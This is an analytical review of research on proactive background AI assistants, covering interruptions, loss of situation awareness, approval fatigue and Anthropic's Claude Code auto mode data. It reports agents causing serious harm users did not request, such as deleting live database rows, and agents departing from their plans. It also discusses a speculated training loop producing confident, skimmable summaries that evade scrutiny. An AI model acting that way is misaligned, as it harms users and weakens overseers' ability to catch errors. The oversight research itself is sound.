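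When an assistant interrupts someone, the subject may matter as much as the length. In *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) watched 24 employees of a financial services contractor for over 700 hours and found that 57% of their stretches of work ended in an interruption. Employees complained about questions that pulled them into a different project or came when they were not at a natural stopping point. One manager called questions about his current project "interactions" because they helped him think. In the 2008 experiment, related questions did no less harm to people's speed or stress levels than unrelated ones, so people may feel that a relevant interruption is harmless when it isn't. But the related questions were only loosely related to the task. One asked about the total number of staff, for example, which does not help anyone answer an email about internships.

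No single number can therefore represent how much a question burdens the user. The burden depends on what she is doing, and an assistant that can see her calendar and open documents could estimate it. Horvitz did a simple version of this by measuring how long people read a message before turning to their calendars. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut delayed its offers to match.

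### Experiments with AI that speaks first

An assistant's offer of help implies something about the person receiving it, unlike an alert or phone call that brings news from other people. A handful of recent experiments have studied how people react to such offers.

Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 programmers use three versions of an AI coding tool. The first responded only to requests. The second could start a conversation or edit the code unprompted, and tried to do so at natural breaks in the task, but did not show what it was working on. The third, Codellaborator, could also act unprompted in this way, but it had its own cursor in the editor to show what the AI was attending to, and it attached conversations to particular lines of code.

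Programmers understood responses faster from the second version, which took the initiative, than from the version that waited for requests, presumably because the help arrived when it was relevant. But the second version disrupted their work and left them less aware of what the AI was doing. Pu and colleagues report that Codellaborator's visible cursor and attached conversations reduced the disruption and made the AI's activity easier to follow, but the study had only 18 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some participants also felt they understood their own code less well and worried about maintaining it later.

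An offer of help can also feel like a criticism. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked American employees to imagine that they were preparing a presentation for a client. In the first of two experiments, with 761 participants, either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor helped, on request or unasked. Participants rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". Compared with requested help, unrequested help from ChatGPT raised the average threat score from 2.37 to 2.70. For the colleague, the score rose much more, from 1.83 to 2.83. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or to use the helper again.

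The second experiment, with 571 participants, compared asking with acting. An imaginary PowerPoint assistant either offered to work on some ideas or announced that it had already drafted the presentation.

| | Threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for help | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| The assistant offered help | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| The assistant acted without asking | 2.84 | 5.08 |

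Asking permission first did not reduce the threat. If this holds for real products, both asking and acting do extra harm that silence avoids. Subtracting two more points from both options in the reminder example raises the threshold for asking from 0.30 to 0.50 and leaves the threshold for acting at 0.925. The assistant should therefore speak up less often, even to ask permission.

This result warrants caution. In the first experiment, whether the user had asked for ChatGPT's help explained less than 1% of the variation in threat scores. In the second, the assistant that offered help told the participant to upload her data, while the one that acted without asking gave her a finished draft, so the two differed in convenience as well as permission. The most important limitation is that participants read a few sentences about an assistant and said what they would do, which Harari and Amir acknowledge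 cannot show whether people reject such help in practice. Presentations also display a person's competence, and someone who feels threatened by help with a presentation may welcome a reminder about an unpaid bill.

People sometimes welcome an assistant that speaks first because they don't know what to ask for. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested this with people who scroll through social media recommendations and grow bored with them. In one version of their program, RED-REC, the AI described what dominated the user's feed and offered a few directions to explore. In the other, a chat window displayed "How can I help you?" and the user had to start the conversation. The 14 people whose AI spoke first browsed an average of 7.4 categories of content, compared with 4.1 for the 14 with the chat window. Half of the chat window group did not open it in the first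 five minutes.

People's sense of control was no lower on average when the AI spoke first, at 5.14 out of 7 compared with 4.89 when it waited. Xie and Qi call this an important null result, but it is weak evidence because each group had only 14 people. Their figures are compatible with a true score for the AI that spoke first anywhere from about half a point lower to one point higher. That version also had clickable options that the other lacked, and these may have contributed as much to the benefits as speaking first did. Even then, RED-REC spoke only after the user had tapped a floating button. Xie and Qi both have email addresses at Xiaohongshu, the social media company whose posts they used. The stakes were also low, since a user can swipe past an unwanted suggestion about travel photos, while an unwanted email to a client is far more serious.

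Together, the experiments suggest that people accept unrequested help more readily when they have no clear goal and little at stake, and less readily when they are concentrating or the work reflects on them. In interviews that Xie and Qi held before building their final version, people wanted more initiative from the AI while commuting and less while comparing products to buy. All these participants were at a screen or imagined being at one, but people using a background assistant are often away from the screen.

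### Quiet agents and talkative ones

Avoiding an interruption also has a drawback that the argument so far has left out. When the assistant asks the writer about the client's reminder, she learns that it reads her invoices, tracks who has paid and is prepared to write to clients on her behalf. If it handles the reminder silently, she learns none of this.

In *Notifications and Awareness*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) logged the computer use of 20 Microsoft employees for a week, then had them turn off email alerts for a second week. On average, little changed. The employees opened Outlook about 22 times an hour with alerts and 19 times without them, and spent about the same share of their time on their main work. But individuals reacted differently. Twelve people checked their email less, by 41% on average, and appeared to concentrate better. The rate for the other eight more than doubled, so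 they had replaced interruptions from alerts with interruptions from checking email.

Of the 18 people who answered the final survey, 17 wanted the alerts back. Some knew the alerts were bad for their work. One liked to keep up with new email but wrote about using alerts, "I know I am more productive when I don't." Another had gone hours without reading messages and fallen behind with colleagues abroad. The study was small, and everyone had the alerts on first, so one week may have been too short for people to adjust. All had also chosen to keep alerts on before the study.

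The first reason for an agent to stay quiet is that most messages can wait. In the first week, employees who responded to alerts at all switched to Outlook immediately for only about a quarter of the alerts. People who delegate work presumably want to think about it less, and if the assistant asks about everything, they may as well do the work themselves. People who are asked too many questions also learn to approve without reading.

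The argument for an agent that messages the user often is that she can't correct a misunderstanding she doesn't know about. If the assistant had told the writer in January that it thought her renewal date was still 31 March, she might have remembered the editor's email and corrected the date in time to renegotiate. Her replies also give the assistant evidence about what she wants, which improves its estimates.

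Horvitz's rule can take some of this into account. If a question is worth two extra points because of what the user learns from it, asking becomes the best option from 0.10 to 0.975. But those extra points should vary between messages. The writer learns a good deal about her assistant from its first question about late payments and almost nothing from the fortieth, which interrupts her just as much. A rule applied to each message separately won't account for this decline. The decline suggests that an assistant should talk more in its first weeks and whenever it begins a new kind of task, and become quieter about work the user has seen it do well.

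An assistant can also inform without asking. The Outlook alerts showed a sender and a subject for about seven seconds, which was often enough for people to decide the message could wait. LookOut had an even quieter setting, best suited to someone at her desk, in which it did not act on its own but put a red check mark on its icon when it would otherwise have acted. The user could hover over the icon to read what it would have done.

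### Checking the silences

Staying silent is also a decision, and someone has to find out how often it is wrong. LookOut could learn from some of its mistaken silences. If it stayed silent about a message and the user opened her calendar within a certain time, it stored the message as an example of when to offer help. This worked because the user was reading the same email as the software. If a background assistant dismisses a letter about overdue tax and the user never opens it, nothing she does afterwards will reveal the mistake.

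She could check a random sample of what the assistant dismissed, but important items are rare, so she would need a large sample. If the assistant dismissed 1,000 emails in a month and ten of them mattered, she could read 50 at random and still have about a 60% chance of finding none of the ten. She would need to read about 260 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Her time would be better spent checking emails that fell just below the threshold for asking. If the assistant gave a hundred of them a probability of 0.25, she should have wanted help with about 25. If she wanted help with 50, the assistant's estimates are too low and it should have been asking. But this check misses mistakes the assistant makes confidently. If it had been confident that the editor's email was about a different contract, it would have put the chance that she needed to hear about it near zero, and the email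 would not have been in the group she checked.

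## What do people stop noticing when work happens in the background?

If the writer still read her own inbox, the assistant's mistake about the editor's email would do little harm, because she would already know the renewal date had moved. Reading email is a chore, but it keeps her informed about her contracts, and she loses that source of information when the assistant reads it for her.

Pilots and plant operators had a similar experience when machines took over parts of their work. In a slide presentation on the out-of-the-loop problem, SA Technologies, Mica Endsley's consulting firm, distinguishes between people's trouble detecting that the automation has failed and their trouble working out what state the system is in.

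### Choosing a route or approving one

In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the effect on people's understanding. Participants made decisions in a car-navigation task, either alone or with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend or make decisions. The experiment compared five conditions.

| Condition | What the expert system did | What the person did |
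|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Chose and acted |
| Decision support | Suggested a choice | Chose and acted |
| Consensual | Chose, and acted if the person agreed | Agreed or refused |
| Monitored | Chose, and acted unless the person objected | Could veto |
| Full automation | Chose and acted | Watched |

After a period of normal work, the expert system failed and everyone had to continue by hand. People who had relied on it took longer to reach a decision than people who had worked manually all along, and those from the fully automated condition were the slowest. Slow decision-making was associated with low situation awareness. Participants who had used the expert system could report the basic facts about as well as the others, but they understood less of what those facts meant.

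Endsley and Kiris considered whether people understood less because they stopped paying attention to a machine that seemed reliable, got less feedback than when doing the task themselves, or took in information passively. They judged passive processing the most likely cause. Having less to do does not easily explain the result, since participants did not report a lower workload as automation increased. Memory research fits the passive processing explanation, since people remember words better when they have produced them than when they have only read them. Similarly, someone who approves a route can skip the comparison they would have to make if they were choosing between two.

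When the writer approves an invoice that her assistant has prepared, she is in the consensual condition. If she lets the assistant send invoices by itself, she moves to full automation, except that participants in that condition were watching a screen and she is not. They also knew when they had to take over, because their expert system stopped working. An assistant that misreads an email keeps running normally, so she gets no such signal.

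### Combining 18 experiments

Single experiments of this kind are small, and their results conflict. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of the four stages described earlier, which run from collecting information to carrying out an action, or if it also covered later stages.

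Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They then used Kendall's tau (τ) to measure how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by outcome. Tau is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

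| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments with data | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. They found no intermediate level of automation that avoided this trade-off, although Endsley and Kiris had favoured intermediate levels.

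These values show how consistently an outcome changed, not by how much. A τ of −0.34 could mean that people lost two seconds after a breakdown or two minutes. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the awareness result only just met it. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. One of the gains came from Endsley's own study with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which had 30 participants.

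The most useful result for someone designing an assistant comes from six experiments that compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also select the action. The τ for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people who need to be able to take over should keep some part in choosing what to do. The figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, Onnasch and Manzey worked on both, and the researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the main results.

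Some support comes from outside their group. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), 12 professional pilots flew with a computer that found and identified targets. When the pilots kept the final decision to release a weapon, they responded faster on a separate monitoring task than when the computer did everything. But the experiment compared their attention while the automation worked, not how well they recovered after it failed.

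### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most of the participants in the meta-analysis were students who had only just learned a laboratory task. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that such results do not carry over to complex workplaces. They note that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In one of these, airline pilots did better with more automation. In another, air traffic controllers did equally well at every level, even after the automation broke down. Neither of the two experiments with military personnel found any effect on awareness, and in one, people did worse with more automation even while the automation was working.

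Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear power plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale control room simulator, with four levels of automation for their operating procedures. More automation did not reliably change performance or workload, but it increased awareness. This effect was large, with the level of automation accounting for about 30% of the variation in awareness once other measured sources were set aside. Operators who don't have to carry out each step of a procedure may have more time to watch the plant as a whole, though that explanation is a guess.

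Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off against similar doubts from Kaber and argued that both simpler and more detailed versions of the model could help designers. In 2020, after the full nuclear study came out, he replied to it with Onnasch, Manzey and Angelia Sebok. They called it an improper test of the lumberjack effect, arguing that it used the wrong kind of automation, assessed awareness badly, lacked a measure of routine performance and may have had too few participants to detect an effect. They also argued that the operators' own ratings gave the effect some support.

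The two sides disagree about what the performance score measured. Jamieson and Skraaning's summary lists it as routine performance and has no entry for recovery after a breakdown. If so, the nuclear experiment is good evidence against the claim that more automation always reduces awareness, but little evidence against the claim about breakdowns. Of the experiments with non-students that they list, only the one with air traffic controllers measured recovery. Its result of no difference is hard to interpret because the ranking method records a tie whenever an experiment is too small to establish a difference.

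A nuclear operator has years of training and spends a whole shift in the control room with the job of watching one plant, while the writer has no training in supervising an assistant and uses it so that she can do something else. In these respects she is closer to the students, or worse off. But she knows her clients and contracts far better than a student knows a task learned that morning, and may spot a wrong fee at a glance.

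Another of Jamieson and Skraaning's objections applies directly to her assistant. They cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had taught pilots a fixed series of automation levels but later stopped. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, so an aircraft is rarely at one level. Similarly, a dot can only read while it looks for work, but it may change a calendar without asking if the user has allowed it. A finding that "more automation" reduces awareness doesn't predict how that mixture will affect it.

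### How researchers measure awareness

The whole dispute assumes that researchers can measure situation awareness. Critics regard the loss of it as a label people give to a mistake afterwards. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. According to SA Technologies' slides, the crew may have mistaken the autopilot's mode and entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. An investigator who says the crew lost awareness of the mode infers this from the wrong descent, then uses it to explain the wrong descent. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made this objection in 2004 to several popular terms in their field, including situation awareness and complacency.

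Endsley's answer was to measure awareness before anything goes wrong. In her method, the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks questions such as how high the aircraft is or which other aircraft will come too close. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record. A person can score badly without having made a mistake, so the reasoning is not circular.

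Some of the research does not meet that standard. Onnasch and colleagues combined direct tests of this kind with indirect signs, such as following a machine's wrong advice. Part of the link they found between automation and low awareness may therefore come from counting errors as evidence of low awareness.

Researchers also disagree about what a direct test should measure. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes situation awareness as knowledge relevant to the task. Adams and Pew, in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, emphasise the process of keeping that knowledge current, which takes mental effort that then isn't available for other work. The difference matters for someone who isn't looking at a screen. The writer doesn't need to remember her notice deadline if she knows where to find it and has a reason to look. She would lose marks on a memory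 test for forgetting the date, but having no reason to look it up is the more serious problem.

### Work the user never sees begin

With a background assistant, the loss of awareness can start at perception, the lowest of Endsley's three levels. The writer was asleep when her assistant read the editor's email and saved a date from it. Participants in the navigation experiment still knew the basic facts under automation, but those facts were on the screen in front of them, so the result doesn't show that people stay aware of work done while they sleep.

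People are unaware of a task they have seen no sign of, but it is unclear how much they learn about it later from messages, activity lists and chance discoveries. Researchers could adapt Endsley's method to measure this by asking users at random moments what their assistant has done since yesterday and comparing the answers with its log. Nobody appears to have published such a test of dots, Muse or Spark, so how much awareness users lose can only be inferred from how the products work.

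Interviews suggest that people look away even when they started the work themselves. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else and coming back only to inspect what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while OpenAI's Codex worked. A third did not look at much of what an agent was doing "unless it is not working". The interviewers had asked for occasions when people accepted AI output without careful evaluation, so the answers don't show how common this is.

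Some of these people had decided that the task didn't deserve closer attention, which can be sensible. If Adams and Pew are right that staying aware takes effort, a user who followed everything her assistant did would use up much of the attention she had hoped to save. A problem arises when she doesn't realise she has stopped following something important. One interviewee said it was possible not to notice at all when very busy.

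### Results without the reasons

A finished payment reminder shows the client's name, a sum and a due date, but not that the assistant found two versions of the invoice and picked the older one. The writer can perceive everything in the reminder and still not know whether it is right, which is a failure of comprehension.

This level has the best evidence. The navigation experiment tested it with an expert system, and Dissanayake and colleagues came close to testing it with an AI agent. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it contained a hidden error but passed the checks. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. After each task, participants rated their confidence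 that the code met every requirement.

Participants were usually confident, whether or not they had fixed the hidden error. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the error remained. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the error and 4.12 when they had not. Less experienced programmers fixed fewer errors but were not correspondingly less confident. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, so time was a better guide than confidence.

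Dissanayake and colleagues then traced what participants had found out in each of the 71 tasks with a hidden error and a usable result:

- In 65 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory check.
- In 40, they examined a risk that was relevant to the requirements.
- In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the error.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.

In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could catch the error by testing a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example. The participant had to understand how the code was supposed to handle refunds to think of that test.

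In five tasks, participants saw the revealing evidence but missed its meaning. This matches Endsley's distinction between perception and comprehension, although Dissanayake and colleagues did not design the experiment to test it. One participant later said they had understood the expected output but not all of the implementation, and had accepted the code after running the tests.

The experiment doesn't show that delegation caused these gaps, because no group wrote the code without an agent, and programmers overlook errors in their own code too. The researchers planted the errors, and some were much harder to find than others. People with background assistants are likely to know less than these participants, who had read the task description, were sitting at the screen and could question the agent immediately. But the size of that difference is unknown.

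### Guessing what the assistant will do next

Suppose the writer has approved two reminders to clients who were late paying. She may not know whether the assistant will send the third without asking, use the same wording with a client she has known for years, or start chasing payments that are only one day late. Predicting what the assistant will do is projection, the highest of Endsley's levels. To do that, she needs to know how the assistant interprets her earlier approvals, but it may have recorded its interpretation in notes she cannot read.

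If the account of their error is correct, the Strasbourg crew also failed to predict what their autopilot would do, even though they had only a fixed set of modes to learn.

There is little evidence about what people stop noticing when AI agents work in the background. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Relying on the plan saves time but fails if the agent departs from it. A background assistant that starts work by itself may not show the user a plan.

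People must also predict when an assistant is likely to be wrong, and Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that these expectations fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task since the failure. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, one good result may be enough for people to relax again, and a background assistant that works well most days would rarely give its user a reason to look closely.

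None of these experiments measured how accurately people predict an agent's next action. The claim that users of background assistants predict these actions poorly is therefore an inference, and it is less certain than the claim about comprehension.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

In a position paper with no experiment of its own, Mitchell and colleagues argue that these losses build on each other. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

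Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say someone has to supervise an agent while it works, because developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance and people who read only the finished output miss errors. But the supervisor has to keep track of the agent's plans, tools and reasoning, which it produces faster than anyone can read, while doing her own work, so she starts to approve things without much thought. She also gets less practice at the task and knows less about the situation, which leaves her less prepared the next time the agent needs correcting.

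In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the practice that would prepare them. Endsley describes a related problem, the automation conundrum, in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of what is happening and less likely to be able to take over.

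Mitchell and colleagues' argument about volume is convincing, but it understates the difficulty with background assistants. They mostly describe a user who is present and struggling to keep up with a stream of approval prompts. The writer was asleep when the editor's email came and had no prompts to keep up with, so slowing the agent down would not have helped her.

Their claim that using an agent wears down the ability to supervise it has weaker support. They rely on research about other kinds of automation, accounts from programmers who find it hard to stay engaged, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. None of these shows that people become worse at supervising an agent after months of doing it. The claim also conflates using an agent with overseeing it, since users get practice at checking only if they check the work closely.

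The programming experiment is a small test of the argument, with mixed results. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 hidden errors in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better. Practice at oversight helped these participants, at least when someone told them what they had missed. People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better or worse at finding the errors than people who rarely did. However, a single session can't reveal slow decline, and 36 people are too few to rule out a difference between frequent and occasional users.

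Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The speed of progress doesn't settle whether people can learn, and the second round suggests that they can. But the participants learned from a report on their mistakes. The writer gets such a report only when a mistake comes to light, and a mistaken silence rarely comes to light.

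The most original part of the paper is about training. Companies use people's reactions to improve their models, and may count an approval as a success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, a company could, without meaning to, train its agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which users would then check even less. For example, if the writer approved the change to her calendar without noticing that it left out her notice deadline, a company that learned only from her approval would count the message as a good one.

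Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but have not measured it. Outsiders would find it hard to check, because they would need to know which approvals a company uses in training and how carefully users read what they approved.

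## Do people catch errors when they are asked to approve or review?

Anthropic has tested how carefully users read the approval prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent, which is something outsiders can't see. An approval prompt is a request to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. The action is often a command to run on the developer's computer, such as deleting a folder, and a developer may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Approval fatigue is the decline in people's care as they answer many prompts.

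### One dangerous command per session

For an experiment reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

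The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Auto mode sends each action to a classifier that looks for anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands the testers approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other two figures below follow by subtraction.

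| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the commands that auto mode failed to stop.

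Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have worked faster or less carefully from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared, which would have helped to rule out such differences.

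The testers also had little reason to worry about damage, since the code wasn't theirs. A developer with years of work on her computer might read more carefully, and would know which folders she must not lose. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a routine one aimed at the wrong folder. So 13.6% could be too low or too high for ordinary work.

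Anthropic does not report how many safe commands auto mode or the testers refused in this experiment, so the comparison lacks a false-alarm rate. This matters because a check that blocked every command would score 100% and be useless. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and takes this as a sign that auto mode catches problems without slowing legitimate work, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

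Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these results. It published them when announcing the change they support, and it says auto mode makes its newer models more practical to leave running for hours, which is how it wants customers to use them. An independent replication would be valuable. Still, real developers would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode.

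Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

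These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode is safer overall. If the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 40 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 0.63 harmful sessions per 1,000 with manual approval and 0.96 with auto mode. Manual approval would then be safer, despite its higher published percentage. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task. The experiment is better evidence because both reviewers judged the same commands.

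On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. On 22 October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans, to take effect the following week. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Claude Code returns to manual approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users may then have to judge the most troublesome actions after weeks of answering few prompts.

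### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic suggests that many users approve single actions by reflex, although it concedes that most of those actions are probably safe.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than a suitable standard requires, which leads to failures. An approval rate doesn't measure how much people check or how many failures result. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous. Some human reviewers face similar odds. About three or four of every 1,000 women who have breast screening in North America have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

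Four invented reviewers might respond as follows:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions refused | Other actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 13.6% of dangers, like the testers | 0.68 on average | about 29 | 97% |
| Catches every danger and is fussy about style | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Catches every danger and refuses nothing else | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

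The first two reviewers approve actions at the same rate, although one stops every dangerous action and the other stops fewer than one on average. A reviewer who refused every dangerous action and nothing else would approve a larger share of actions than Anthropic's users do. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, someone has to know which actions should have been refused, as the vendor did in the experiment.

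In the same example, a reviewer with a 13.6% detection rate would let through more than four of the five dangerous actions on average. If her chance of catching each action is the same and independent of the others, there is a 48% chance that she stops none of them. At the 5% rate from late in the testers' sessions, that chance is 77%. Auto mode, at 89%, would stop 4.45 on average, but there would still be a 44% chance that at least one got through.

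The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users are willing to refuse, but it doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than single commands. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have remembered another requirement, and they know best what they want. To review a single command, they have to answer a narrower, more technical question, such as whether it could delete something important. Plans probably contain more that users would want to change, so people who read both equally carefully would still reject more plans. A fair comparison would need plans with known errors.

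Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have turned off the permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

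Turning off prompts can be sensible, for example when a developer is working on a disposable copy of a project and has little to lose. But it shows that many people didn't think the prompts were worth their time. It also makes the 97% figure harder to interpret, because that figure covers only the prompts that users had left on.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

A person can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how Claude Code users' behavior changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns to interrupting about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts on a request until it next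 stops.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise no less than new users, but do it differently. New users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users' higher interruption rate reflects active monitoring and perhaps better judgement about when to intervene.

The reasons users gave for interrupting Claude suggest that some, but not all, interruptions catch errors. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7% because the user already had enough help, and 7% because the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic doesn't break these reasons down by user experience, so it is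 unclear whether experienced users make more corrections or only get impatient more often.

Greater use of full auto-approval is unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose experience changed only the share of sessions on full auto-approval, and all sessions had the same number of turns. To produce the published averages, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others. A difference that large is possible, but it seems more likely that experienced users also behave differently or attempt harder tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could explain some of the rise.

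Users can also interrupt more turns while supervising each action less. New users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users 9%. If a new user's turn contains 10 actions on average and an experienced user's contains 20, the new user interrupts 5 times per 1,000 actions and the experienced user 4.5 times. Anthropic does not report how the length of turns changes with experience. Across all users, the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest turns almost doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, to more than 45 minutes.

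Heavy users may always have been more willing to let an agent work alone. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. Anthropic also reports that between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If results can improve while interventions fall, a rise in interruptions isn't by itself evidence of better supervision.

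*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check from an outside dataset of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that developers agreed to publish. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Far more often, they waited for the agent to finish and then objected. A language model classified about 46% of their prompts as correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. These developers were early adopters who chose to make their sessions public, so others may be less demanding.

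Code could still be insecure when users objected often. Users objected about as often when the agent had written nearly all of the code as when it had written none, but an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in code that agents wrote almost entirely, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a scanner's warning isn't always a real weakness. But the result would make sense if people object to problems they can see, such as a button that doesn't work, and miss those that cause no visible trouble.

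There is good evidence that experienced users change how they supervise, but little evidence that they get better at choosing what to check, because neither dataset records how many of the agent's errors went unnoticed.

It is even less clear what would happen when the user is absent. The greater use of auto-approval could easily carry over, since a writer who has been happy with her assistant for months may let it send payment reminders without asking. But the increase in interruptions, which Anthropic offers as reassurance, could not carry over, because nobody can interrupt an assistant that reads an email at 2.10 am while its user sleeps.

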